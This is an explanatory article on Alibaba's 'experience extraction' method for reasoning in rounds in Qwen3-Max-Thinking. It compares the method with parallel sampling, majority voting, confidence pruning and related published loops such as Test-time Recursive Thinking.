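# Experience extraction in Qwen3-Max-Thinking: reasoning in rounds at inference time

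## What Alibaba announced in January 2026

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. The team announced it on 26 January 2026 in a launch message that TestingCatalog reproduced. According to an article by Crystal Liu that Alibaba Cloud reposted from Alibaba's news site Alizila, the model has over a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alibaba judged it comparable on 19 benchmarks to GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were then the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

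The Qwen team's release post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits* (2026), which appeared on Alibaba Cloud's blog, presents two innovations. The first is tool use, in which the model decides when to search the web, consult its memory of the user or run code. The second is a way of using extra computation on a hard question. The model makes a limited number of attempts, a step called "take-experience" condenses the lessons from these attempts into a short text, and the model reasons again using that text. The only public description of this second innovation is one six-sentence paragraph.

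### Terms in Alibaba's paragraph

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. It writes them one at a time, and each takes computation, so the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much computation went into an answer. Providers also charge by the token. VentureBeat reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking launched at $1.20 per million tokens read and $6.00 per million written, for inputs of ordinary length.

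A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question, from the first reasoning step to an answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different trajectories and sometimes to different answers.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can consider at once. TestingCatalog reported a window of 262,144 tokens for the Qwen3-Max line. The question, the reasoning so far and anything the model uses from earlier attempts must all fit inside it.

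Test-time scaling means using more computation while a model answers, without changing its weights, to get better answers. Sequential scaling lets the model think for longer or go over its work again, so that later reasoning can build on earlier reasoning. *Think Twice*, a 2025 paper, proposes a sequential method called Multi-round Thinking, in which a model refines its reasoning over repeated passes. Sequential scaling adds delay because each pass has to wait for the one before. Parallel scaling runs N trajectories on the same question at the same time and combines them into one answer, for example by majority vote. With enough hardware, this takes little longer than a single trajectory, but the trajectories can't use each other's intermediate results.

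Alibaba's method combines the two directions by keeping some parallel capacity, though less of it, and adding rounds. Each round is a single pass in which the model reasons using whatever information earlier rounds provided.

### The argument, claim by claim

In the six sentences, Alibaba begins its argument by saying that running more trajectories in parallel "often yields redundant reasoning". For example, a model that attempts a geometry problem sixty-four times may start by proving the same lemma every time. Alibaba doesn't report how much the trajectories overlap, and "often" leaves open the possibility that extra trajectories add something new on some questions. But parallel scaling is an established technique, so anyone with access to a language model can test the claim.

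If much of the parallel work is duplicated, the model can do without some of it. The Qwen team therefore limits N, the number of parallel trajectories, and uses the saved computation for what it calls iterative self-reflection. For example, the computation needed for 32 parallel trajectories could instead cover four rounds of eight, minus what it takes to write and read the notes between rounds. (These numbers are illustrative, since Alibaba gives none.) Redundancy alone does not justify adding rounds, because the saved computation could also go to one much longer trajectory or a separate check of the candidate answers, or Alibaba could leave it unused and offer a cheaper service. Further rounds are the best use of it only if the model can do something in a later round that it could not do in the first.

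Experience extraction is supposed to distil key insights from past rounds. Alibaba says this saves the model from deriving known conclusions again and lets it concentrate on what is still uncertain. The second benefit is the more ambitious claim, because it requires the model to tell the settled parts of a problem from the unsettled ones. "Known" can only mean "reached in an earlier round" here, since Alibaba mentions no check that a conclusion is correct before it enters the distilled notes.

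Alibaba says that distilled notes use the context window more efficiently than the simpler approach of including the earlier trajectories in full, so more of what happened earlier fits into the same space. The company introduces this point with the word "crucially", but it has the least published support of any part of the argument. All the scores Alibaba gives for the method compare it with parallel sampling and aggregation, and none compares distilled notes with raw trajectories.

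Alibaba reported that the method scored higher on five benchmarks than parallel sampling and aggregation while using roughly the same number of tokens. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show which part caused the gain, which might come from the notes, a second look at the problem, or a better way of choosing the final answer. The result could hold even if one of the reasons offered for it were wrong, but those reasons still matter for predicting where else the method would succeed. For example, capping the number of parallel trajectories (N) discards useful attempts when the trajectories overlap little, and later rounds start at a disadvantage if the notes omit the one observation that mattered.

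### What Alibaba did not disclose

The paragraph is too short to serve as a recipe. The table sets each missing detail beside the nearest thing that Alibaba states.

| Detail | What Alibaba states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| N | The method limits it | The number, and whether a round runs several trajectories or only one |
| Rounds | There are several | How many, and whether harder questions get more |
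| Prompts | Nothing | The instructions for reflecting and for extracting insights |
| Distilled notes | They hold "key insights" | Their length and form, and whether each round rewrites them or adds to them |
| Stopping rule | Nothing | A fixed number of rounds, or a test such as agreement between answers |
| Final answer | Nothing | The last round's answer, a vote, or a separate selection step |
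| Training | Reinforcement learning for the model in general | Whether the model ever practised the loop during training |
| Token counts | "Roughly the same" as the parallel method | Tokens per question, and whether the count covers text read as well as text written |

The most important omission in practice is whether Alibaba trained the model to reason in rounds. For tool use, Alibaba describes initial fine-tuning followed by further training on diverse tasks, with feedback from rules and other models. It describes nothing comparable for the rounds. If the model learned to write and use such notes during training, a developer who wraps the same loop around another model may see much less benefit. If the loop relies only on prompting, it should transfer more easily.

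How notes from different rounds relate is also partly a guess. Alibaba calls the strategy "experience-cumulative", which suggests that the notes build up from round to round, but the term does not make clear whether old notes stay in place or each extraction produces a new text.

### The Chinese term and the press accounts

The Chinese name of the step is 经验提取, literally "experience extraction". It appears in *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), a report by the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The verb 提取 means to extract or withdraw, so "take" in Alibaba's English version is probably a loose translation. The Chinese phrase for the whole strategy, 经验积累式、多轮迭代, means roughly "accumulating experience, iterating over many rounds", which matches the English.

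Several accounts of the method add claims that Alibaba did not make. Alibaba complained about separate trajectories that duplicate one another, whereas 量子位 explained that the model will no longer waste tokens by returning mid-reasoning to conclusions it has already reached. That repetition is also a real problem, but it occurs within a single trajectory.

VentureBeat went further, reporting that the model can identify dead ends without following them to the end. Alibaba's paragraph doesn't mention this. It describes a step that works on past rounds, whereas abandoning a trajectory early requires judging it while it is still running. A note such as "this approach failed" could keep a later round from trying the approach again, but that is an inference about the notes, and a different ability from stopping early. VentureBeat also wrote of "massive performance jumps", although the reported gains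 are between 2 and 3.4 points.

Liu's article for Alizila shifts the meaning more subtly. Liu writes of insights from "prior interaction rounds" and of "raw interaction histories", which sounds like a memory of the user's conversation with the chatbot. The Qwen team's own post is the better guide. It uses "past rounds" and "raw trajectories" and contrasts them with parallel trajectories, so the rounds must be the model's own passes over one question.

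### The 2025 preview and its perfect scores

Alibaba had already used the word "heavy" for something else in September 2025, when Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the underlying model, *Qwen3-Max*, included a section headed "Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Heavy)". The reasoning version was still in training, but Alibaba reported that it had already scored 100 per cent on AIME 25 and HMMT, two sets of problems from difficult American school mathematics contests. It credited the scores to a code interpreter combined with parallel test-time compute, which, according to The Decoder, lets the model run several solutions at once.

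The Qwen team released an early preview at the beginning of November. According to ToolNavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking*, the team presented it as an intermediate checkpoint of a model still in training, and again linked the perfect scores to tools and expanded computation. However, Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* reports the 100 per cent results without mentioning the code interpreter or the parallel runs, and attributes the model's strength to step-by-step solutions.

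The perfect scores are therefore no evidence for experience extraction, because they came from a setup that let the model compute answers with code and ran its extra reasoning in parallel. Four months later, Alibaba compared its new method against a baseline of parallel sampling and aggregation. "Heavy mode" is best read as the name of a setting that uses extra computation, through a technique that changed between September and January. Alibaba does not say whether the January baseline was the procedure that produced the contest scores.

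### Could users select heavy mode?

Alibaba's release material gives no sign that users could use the test-time scaling method. The January post describes adaptive tool use as "now available" at Qwen Chat, the company's chatbot, but doesn't say this about that method. Its sample code calls the model as qwen3-max-2026-01-23 and has one relevant switch, enable_thinking, which turns on ordinary reasoning. VentureBeat's price breakdown lists separate charges for web search and search agents, but none for heavy mode.

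The post could have left out a menu option, or the system could have started the loop by itself on hard questions. But a customer who paid for the API in January had no documented way to request the setting behind the improved scores, and so no direct way to check them. The customer could still imitate the loop by calling the model several times, asking it to summarise what it had learned, and calling it again with the summary. But they would have to guess every entry in the table above, so a failed imitation would be little evidence about Alibaba's version.

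The January post also did not refer readers to a paper, and its suggested citation is the post itself. The September 2025 announcement had ended with three references, including the Qwen3 technical report and a paper on the long-context training technique it used. In later Qwen announcements, Alibaba promises technical reports on how performance grows with the number and variety of training environments, rather than on experience extraction. By August 2026 Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card for its newest flagship, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A paper on the method could exist under another name, but none of these announcements refers to one.

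### Later Qwen models

Alibaba's announcements of its next releases do not mention the method. The first, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* from February 2026, lists three modes in Qwen Chat: auto, thinking and fast. Its comparison table gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking's ordinary scores from January, such as 87.4 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and omits the higher heavy-mode results. The announcement does describe a way to save space in the context window during long web searches. Once search-tool responses exceed a set length, the system deletes the older ones. This is cruder than distilling, and it applies to retrieved material rather than the model's own reasoning.

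In May, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* introduced Qwen3.7-Max, again without mentioning heavy mode or experience extraction. For reasoning tasks, it recommends an instruction that sets "reasoning effort" to its highest level and tells the model to validate its assumptions and consider alternatives. A new option, preserve_thinking, keeps the model's reasoning from all earlier turns of a conversation in the context. Alibaba recommends it for agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. This is close to the practice that the January post dismissed as naive, but the purpose is different, because an agent continues one long task while heavy mode returns to the same question.

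Qwen3.8-Max followed in August. The announcement, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces in English translation, does not mention the method either. Users choose between low, medium and xhigh reasoning effort, and preserve_thinking is on by default. The announcement does describe a different kind of work in rounds. In one demonstration, the model reproduced a research paper and then tried to improve on it over four rounds, testing 18 ideas and using each round's results to form the next hypotheses. Those rounds drew on the outcomes of real training runs, whereas in January Alibaba had mentioned only self-reflection.

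TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) dates Qwen4-Max to 16 November. The key points in PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, are a new architecture, lower prices and a fall of 24 to 35 per cent in tokens per task on an internal office-work benchmark. They don't include experience extraction, but a summary can easily leave out a paragraph, so this is weaker evidence than its absence from the earlier full announcements.

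Alibaba has not explained why the method disappeared from view. Two developments may have reduced the need for it. Context windows grew from 262,144 tokens to about a million, which eases the shortage of space that the notes were meant to address. Ordinary performance also rose. Qwen3.7-Max scored 41.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, compared with 36.5 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in heavy mode. Neither development proves that Alibaba gave the method up, since it could be running the loop inside a product or using it to produce training data without announcing it.

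## Parallel sampling, the method used for comparison

Alibaba's baseline, parallel sampling and aggregation, goes back to self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Until then, a model solving reasoning problems usually picked the most likely token at every step and produced a single answer. The Google team randomly sampled 40 lines of reasoning per problem instead and kept the most frequent answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The technique assumes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do.

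### Three ways to combine the attempts

Majority voting counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one, even if it has less than half the votes. It needs no second model, but the answers must be short enough to compare. Best-of-N passes each attempt to a scorer, usually a separately trained model, and returns the attempt with the highest score. It can return a correct answer that appeared only once, if the scorer rates it highest. In model-written aggregation, a language model reads all the attempts and writes one answer. It can choose among them or combine correct steps from several flawed attempts, so its answer may be one that no attempt reached.

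*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on groups of eight attempts. The table gives the results for attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on two mathematics contests of 30 problems each. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the aggregated answers, once with only a prompt and once after reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

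| Way of answering | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 69.3 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote over eight | 78.7 | 44.6 |
| Best of eight, with a 72-billion-parameter scorer | 69.6 | 38.5 |
| Model-written answer, prompt only | 76.7 | 48.6 |
| Model-written answer, after training | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| At least one of the eight attempts is right | 83.5 | 61.7 |

The scorer barely beat a single attempt on one contest and did worse than a single attempt on the other. Whether voting or prompted aggregation did better also depended on the contest. "Aggregation" can therefore be a weak baseline or a strong one, and Alibaba Cloud's post does not specify which kind it used or how many attempts it combined.

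Counting identical answers would not work on LiveCodeBench, one of the five benchmarks, because its answers are computer programs and two correct programs rarely match word for word. Alibaba could have grouped the programs by their output, scored them or had a model write the final version. On the benchmarks with short answers, any of the three methods is possible.

### Finding a right answer and selecting it

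Suppose that each attempt at a question has probability p of being right. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its questions, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Averaging p first and then applying the formula overestimates pass@k. For example, a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an average p of 0.5. The formula predicts 99.6 per cent for eight attempts, but the true figure is 50 per cent.

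Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts is correct, but a user needs the system to pick out the correct one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls these two quantities coverage and selection. Coverage leads to correct answers for the user only where those answers can be verified, for example by a proof checker or a good test suite for code. Elsewhere the system has to choose among the attempts without verification, and a vote over many attempts can succeed only if the model's most common answer is correct.

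### Two questions with numbers

If a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, the right answer wins the vote as soon as it appears twice. With eight attempts, this happens 89 per cent of the time. When all eight answers differ, a random tie-break sometimes picks the right one, which raises the vote's accuracy to about 90 per cent.

On another question, the right answer appears in 30 per cent of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 50 per cent, and various other answers in the remaining 20 per cent. The probability that eight attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94 per cent. But on average the right answer gets only 2.4 votes, while the most common wrong answer gets four. The table shows how voting performs as N grows, with ties broken at random.

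| N | Vote is right when the right answer has 40% and errors scatter | Vote is right when the right answer has 30% and one error has 50% | At least one attempt is right in the 30% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 61% | 30% | 76% |
| 8 | 90% | 26% | 94% |
| 16 | over 99% | 18% | over 99% |

More attempts make the vote more accurate if the model is more likely to produce the right answer than any other single answer, even if the right answer appears in fewer than half of the attempts. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong, even though it becomes almost certain that at least one attempt is right.

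For weak models, voting makes a right answer less likely on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 attempts at each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because it improved greatly on a few questions. Both are small models without reasoning training, and Llama started close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so these rates don't carry over to a model like Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

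Voting also discards right answers from stronger models. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) entered OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of 50 olympiad-level problems. The model made eight attempts per problem, and a vote weighted slightly towards confident attempts chose the answer. It solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in its best run. In an analysis posted by the contest's hosts, 20 attempts by the same model included a right answer on about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the difference to selection, but this overstates the loss from selection, because 20 attempts are more likely than eight to include a right answer.

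These cases give Alibaba a good reason to try something other than increasing N. If the right answer is already among the attempts but in the minority, finding it requires examining the reasoning instead of counting answers. But a model can also do that by reading the attempts once and writing an answer, so this isn't yet a reason to prefer several rounds.

### Does a larger N mostly repeat the same reasoning?

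Alibaba's complaint about redundant reasoning is that attempts repeat work, which uses tokens and adds nothing. Attempts can also reach the same answer, and a vote relies on that agreement as evidence. The number of matching answers doesn't measure how much work the attempts repeated.

The measurement closest to Alibaba's claim is how often separate attempts at a problem reach the same answer. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four reasoning models 16 times on each of more than 100 problems and compared every pair of attempts at the same problem. Over 80 per cent of pairs reached the same answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the figure was 94.5 per cent. The paper treats this as computation wasted on equivalent reasoning. But accurate attempts often agree even when they are independent. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, two independent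 attempts will both be right 81 per cent of the time.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between the first few hundred tokens of two attempts predicts whether their final answers match. The prediction scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attempts with the same answer may reach it by different routes, or all attempts at a problem may start in much the same way. Neither result shows how many tokens the model spends proving the same thing again.

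Further attempts are wasteful once the vote is settled. If the first 16 attempts all give the same answer, the next 496 are unlikely to overturn it. Tu and colleagues trained a small model to predict which unfinished attempts would reach the same answer, and let only some of those finish. This used between 52.5 and 91.6 per cent fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 80 to 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a difference of three problems, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 66.2 to 63.1 per cent for DeepSeek-8B.

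Models also repeat themselves when they reason in sequence. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) added the word "Wait" to the finished responses of four models and prompted them again with everything written so far. On AIME 2024 problems, the answer stayed the same in 70 to 99 per cent of cases. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7 per cent of the time. Moving computation from parallel attempts to later rounds therefore removes redundancy only if the distilled notes change what the model does in those rounds.

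### Where the gains level off

Increasing N soon stops improving accuracy on questions that are already easy for a model. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 attempts, and had a second model pick the most consistent answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 per cent with one attempt, 99.2 with three and 99.6 with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one attempt. The smaller Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at around ten attempts and fell slightly beyond fifteen. On HotpotQA, where questions require information from several documents, 20 attempts raised Flash-Lite's score by only 0.4 points. The study was small, with 250 questions for Flash-Lite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's initial score of 98 per cent left almost no room for improvement.

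On harder questions, the gains continue over more attempts but require more computation. In Bahuguna's experiment, going from 32 to 64 attempts added about 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1 point for Llama-3-8B. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised Qwen3-8B from 68 to 82 per cent on AIME 2025. This large gain took 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens. A service that answers millions of questions could rarely use that much computation.

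When total computing time is fixed, a larger N can reduce the number of problems solved. Nitarach's contest allowed five hours on a single graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average with eight attempts per problem, but only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time and was less often right.

How much accuracy Alibaba lost by limiting N therefore depends on a number it did not publish. Cutting 512 attempts to 64 would often make little difference. Cutting eight to four would lower the vote's accuracy in the 40 per cent example from 90 to 61 per cent, and later rounds would have to make up that loss before they produced any net gain.

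### How often the errors coincide

Voting works best when wrong attempts give different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong attempts give the same answer for two sizes of Qwen3 model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. Each model made eight attempts at every question in both modes, so the weights stayed the same and only the reasoning changed. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched for Qwen3-32B.

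| Benchmark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (open answers) | 19% | 10% |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 49% | 30% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 74% | 61% |

For comparison, wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options in GPQA Diamond would match only a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it in all ten pairings of model size and benchmark, which makes them harder to outvote. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score with or without reasoning.

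Attempts at one question are independent in the sense that none can read another. Their errors coincide because the same model wrote them all, and a wrong answer that tempts it once will tempt it again. A standard formula puts a price on this. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then N attempts make a vote about as steady as

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

uncorrelated ones. Nitarach gives the example of ρ = 0.3, where eight attempts are worth 2.6. At ρ = 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. The formula concerns how steady the vote is, though, and a steady vote can still be wrong.

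It is also hard to make the errors differ. Nitarach gave some of the eight attempts different instructions, such as to try small cases first or to work backwards. The three mixtures of instructions scored 40, 40 and 38, against an average of 39.3 for identical instructions. Different models can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

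These results support a narrower version of Alibaba's premise, that extra attempts by one model add less new evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. They don't show that notes would add more, and the model that writes the notes is as prone to the popular wrong answer as the model that voted for it.

### What parallel sampling does well

Because the trajectories are sampled independently, a false lemma in one can spoil that trajectory's vote but can't affect the other N−1. Another trajectory may still make the same mistake independently. If the trajectories are given a shared text, an error in it reaches all of them, so their subsequent agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

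Parallel attempts also avoid the delay that extra rounds add, though on real systems N attempts take somewhat longer than one. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B-Thinking was run on AIME 2025, waiting took up 40 per cent of the time needed to generate a trajectory. The attempts were presumably competing for the same hardware.

A system can also avoid some of the computation that a large N requires by stopping weak trajectories before they finish. Deep Think with Confidence, or DeepConf, does this without extra training, and Fu and colleagues tested it on five open-weight models. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, treating the model as confident when nearly all the probability falls on one token and unsure when several are plausible. An average over the whole trajectory can hide a short breakdown in the reasoning, so DeepConf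 averages confidence over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens and looks for the window with the lowest average.

The online version saves tokens while the model is still writing:

1. The model completes 16 trajectories, and DeepConf records the weakest stretch of each.
2. From these, DeepConf sets a threshold. The aggressive setting uses the level that only the most confident 10 per cent reach, and the cautious setting the level that 90 per cent reach.
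3. The model starts further trajectories, and DeepConf stops any whose confidence falls below the threshold.
4. The surviving trajectories vote, with more weight for the more confident ones. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95 per cent of the weight, or when the number of trajectories reaches its limit, 512 in the main tests.

With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the aggressive setting scored 97.9 per cent, compared with 97.1 for an ordinary vote over 512 trajectories, and generated 84.7 per cent fewer tokens. An offline version lets all 512 trajectories finish, keeps the most confident tenth and then votes. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same contest, compared with 97.0 for the ordinary vote and 91.8 for a single attempt. The paper's abstract reports the 99.9 per cent score and the 84.7 per cent saving in one sentence, but the saving comes from the aggressive setting, and the offline version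 saves no tokens.

The benefit varied by model and contest. On HMMT 2025, the aggressive online setting raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.8 to 77.6 per cent while using 64.4 per cent fewer tokens, but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 92.8 to 92.0 per cent. When the offline version kept only the tenth of gpt-oss-120b's responses with the most confident final 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent. Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's confidence in wrong reasoning, which this kind of filter favours.

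Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from discarding trajectories, because weighting the votes adds little. In the offline tests, weighting all 512 trajectories by their average confidence changed the score by at most 0.4 points. Althoubi tested confidence signals in 280 combinations across eight models and five benchmarks, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote. These tests used eight attempts and no filtering, so they don't contradict DeepConf's main result.

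Pruning by similarity has weaknesses too. *Hidden States as Early Signals* warns that trajectories with similar wording may still contain different reasoning, so removing apparent duplicates can delete a correct one. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), which combines early voting with pruning, reports that a rival similarity-based method was less stable on harder AIME problems, where it can remove useful variety from the vote.

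Alibaba described its baseline as "standard", which suggests that it did not include pruning of this kind. Dropping weak trajectories early and voting on the rest would have freed tokens within the same budget for more attempts, or for a model to read the best ones. Alibaba published no comparison with a system that does this.

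## How reasoning in rounds with experience extraction works

In Alibaba's loop, trajectories are independent only in the first round. Each later trajectory starts from text that earlier ones produced. The reconstruction below separates what Alibaba Cloud states about each step from what readers have to infer.

1. The model runs N trajectories on the question, with the current notes in its prompt. In the first round there are no notes. Alibaba states that N is limited and that the model uses insights from past rounds. That the notes enter as ordinary text, and that trajectories in the same round can't read one another, is inference.
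2. The model distils the finished trajectories into notes. Alibaba states this, but not whether the model reads all N trajectories together or one at a time.
3. The system combines the new notes with the old ones. This step is an inference from the word "cumulative".
4. The model begins another round with the updated notes. Alibaba states that there are several rounds, but not what ends them.
5. The system chooses one final answer. Alibaba doesn't mention this step, but a benchmark needs a single answer to mark.

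In symbols, let q be the question, M(r) the notes after round r, and y(r,i) the i-th trajectory of that round. Then

y(r,i) = solve(q, M(r−1)) for i = 1, …, N

M(r) = extract(q, M(r−1), y(r,1), …, y(r,N)).

With R rounds, the model writes N × R trajectories and extracts notes at least R − 1 times.

The unstated details affect what the loop can do. If the extraction step reads only the latest trajectories and ignores M(r−1), an insight from round one reaches round four only if the model keeps restating it. Parallel-Distill-Refine, a related method from 2025, works this way, writing a fresh summary each round. If notes are only added and never removed, both useful insights and mistakes remain.

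Alibaba wants the model to concentrate on uncertain points, and the clearest sign of uncertainty is two trajectories reaching different answers. If each round ran only one trajectory (N = 1), the model could compare answers only between rounds. This makes it more likely that each round runs at least two, though Alibaba doesn't confirm it.

The system could choose the final answer by a vote over the last round or over all rounds. The trajectories in the last round all use the same notes, so their votes are no longer independent. A vote over all rounds would include the independent attempts from round one, but it would also count earlier answers even if later rounds produced reasons to reject them.

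Other developers are no more open about such settings. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, says the implementation details of "heavy thinking" at several leading developers are "largely undisclosed". Meituan's version has a stage of parallel reasoning, then a second stage that Meituan calls heavy thinking.

### Published methods with a similar loop

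Test-time Recursive Thinking (TRT), which researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California San Diego published in February 2026, has the structure that Alibaba describes. It makes few attempts per round, runs many rounds and keeps a short list of lessons. Recycling Search Experience (RSE), the method in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026), is closer to Alibaba's wording. It appeared in the same month as Alibaba's post, and its stated aim is to stop models from rederiving conclusions and returning to known dead ends. Nothing public shows that Qwen uses either method.

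| | Alibaba's description | TRT on programming problems | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per round | "Limited" | 2 | 32 |
| Rounds | Several | 8 | 4, counting the first |
| Content of the notes | "Key insights" | Lessons, mainly from failures | Conclusions and failures |
| Passed on besides notes | Not stated | The best program so far | Nothing |
| Final answer | Not stated | Chosen with the help of self-written tests | No choice; the score is the average over the last round's attempts |

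Both methods work with existing models through prompting alone, so a loop of this kind can bring some gain without special training.

### How Test-time Recursive Thinking works

Each round of TRT has three stages, called generate, select and reflect.

In the generate stage, the model makes its attempts, each with the list of lessons and its own strategy. For a programming problem, one attempt might order the operations greedily while another searches over a parameter. The strategies are meant to keep the attempts from all using the model's most likely approach. Nitarach's general instructions, such as "work backwards", which the previous section described, didn't improve a vote among eight attempts. TRT's strategies are more specific, because they are made for one problem and can change as the list of lessons grows.

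*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) takes the same idea further within a single batch. A planner writes a separate outline for each attempt, and the model writes the full solution from that outline. The aim is to raise pass@k by keeping the attempts from repeating the same mistake.

In the select stage, TRT looks for the best attempt without an answer key. On programming problems, the model writes test cases and the system runs the candidate programs on them. The model is prompted to include the examples in the problem statement and tests that distinguish between the candidates, such as inputs at the edge of the allowed range. Contest mathematics has no programs to test, so TRT takes a majority vote over the answers from the rounds so far.

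In the reflect stage, the model acts as a reviewer. The prompt instructs it to rank the solutions by correctness, then efficiency, and to extract specific lessons from the failures, leaving out general tips and anything already on the list.

The list mostly records what to avoid. On mathematics problems it is called an "Empirical Mistakes List" and contains earlier answers that the model judged wrong, each with an explanation of the error. The model can misjudge an answer, so a correct one can end up on the list. The model also receives a summary of the previous round's solution, with a warning that the solution may be wrong. If the model reaches a different answer, it has to explain where the earlier solution failed.

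TRT grew out of a simpler method by largely the same researchers. *Knowledge Flow* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had the model answer the question and edit the list in the same pass, so it needed no separate extraction step. In each round the model could add one item, drop one item or do both, which let it remove an item that later turned out to be false.

### An example from AtCoder

The TRT researchers illustrate the method with a problem from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. They call it "Replace", but their description matches a different AtCoder problem, "Cost to Flip", so the name is probably a mistake. According to Luogu's *Cost to Flip*, the problem gives two rows of zeros and ones, A and B, and a cost for each position. Each move flips one position of A, and its cost is the sum of the costs of all positions where A then holds a 1. The goal is to turn A into B at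 the lowest total cost.

The difficulty lies in positions that hold a 1 in both rows, because switching them off and back on can lower the total cost even though they already match. Suppose that A is 1111, B is 1000, and the prices are 100, 1, 1 and 1. Flipping only the last three positions costs 102 + 101 + 100 = 303, because the first position's price counts after every move. Switching the first position off, flipping the other three, and then switching it back on costs 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 100 = 106. According to evima's editorial *C - Cost to Flip*, the player has a choice only at positions that hold a 1 in both rows. In the cheapest solution, a position that differs between the rows flips exactly once, and one that holds a 0 in both never flips.

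The model had failed this problem in ten independent attempts. In the first four rounds of TRT, it tried sorting the flips by price and searching over a parameter. The programs passed most of the model's own tests but failed the official tests because they never flipped positions that already matched.

By the end of round four, the list included a diagnosis that a rigid order of flips misses the savings from temporarily switching matching positions off. The proposed fix in the same note was to vary the number of such positions and use running totals to compute the cost. Another note was about an off-by-one error in searching a sorted list.

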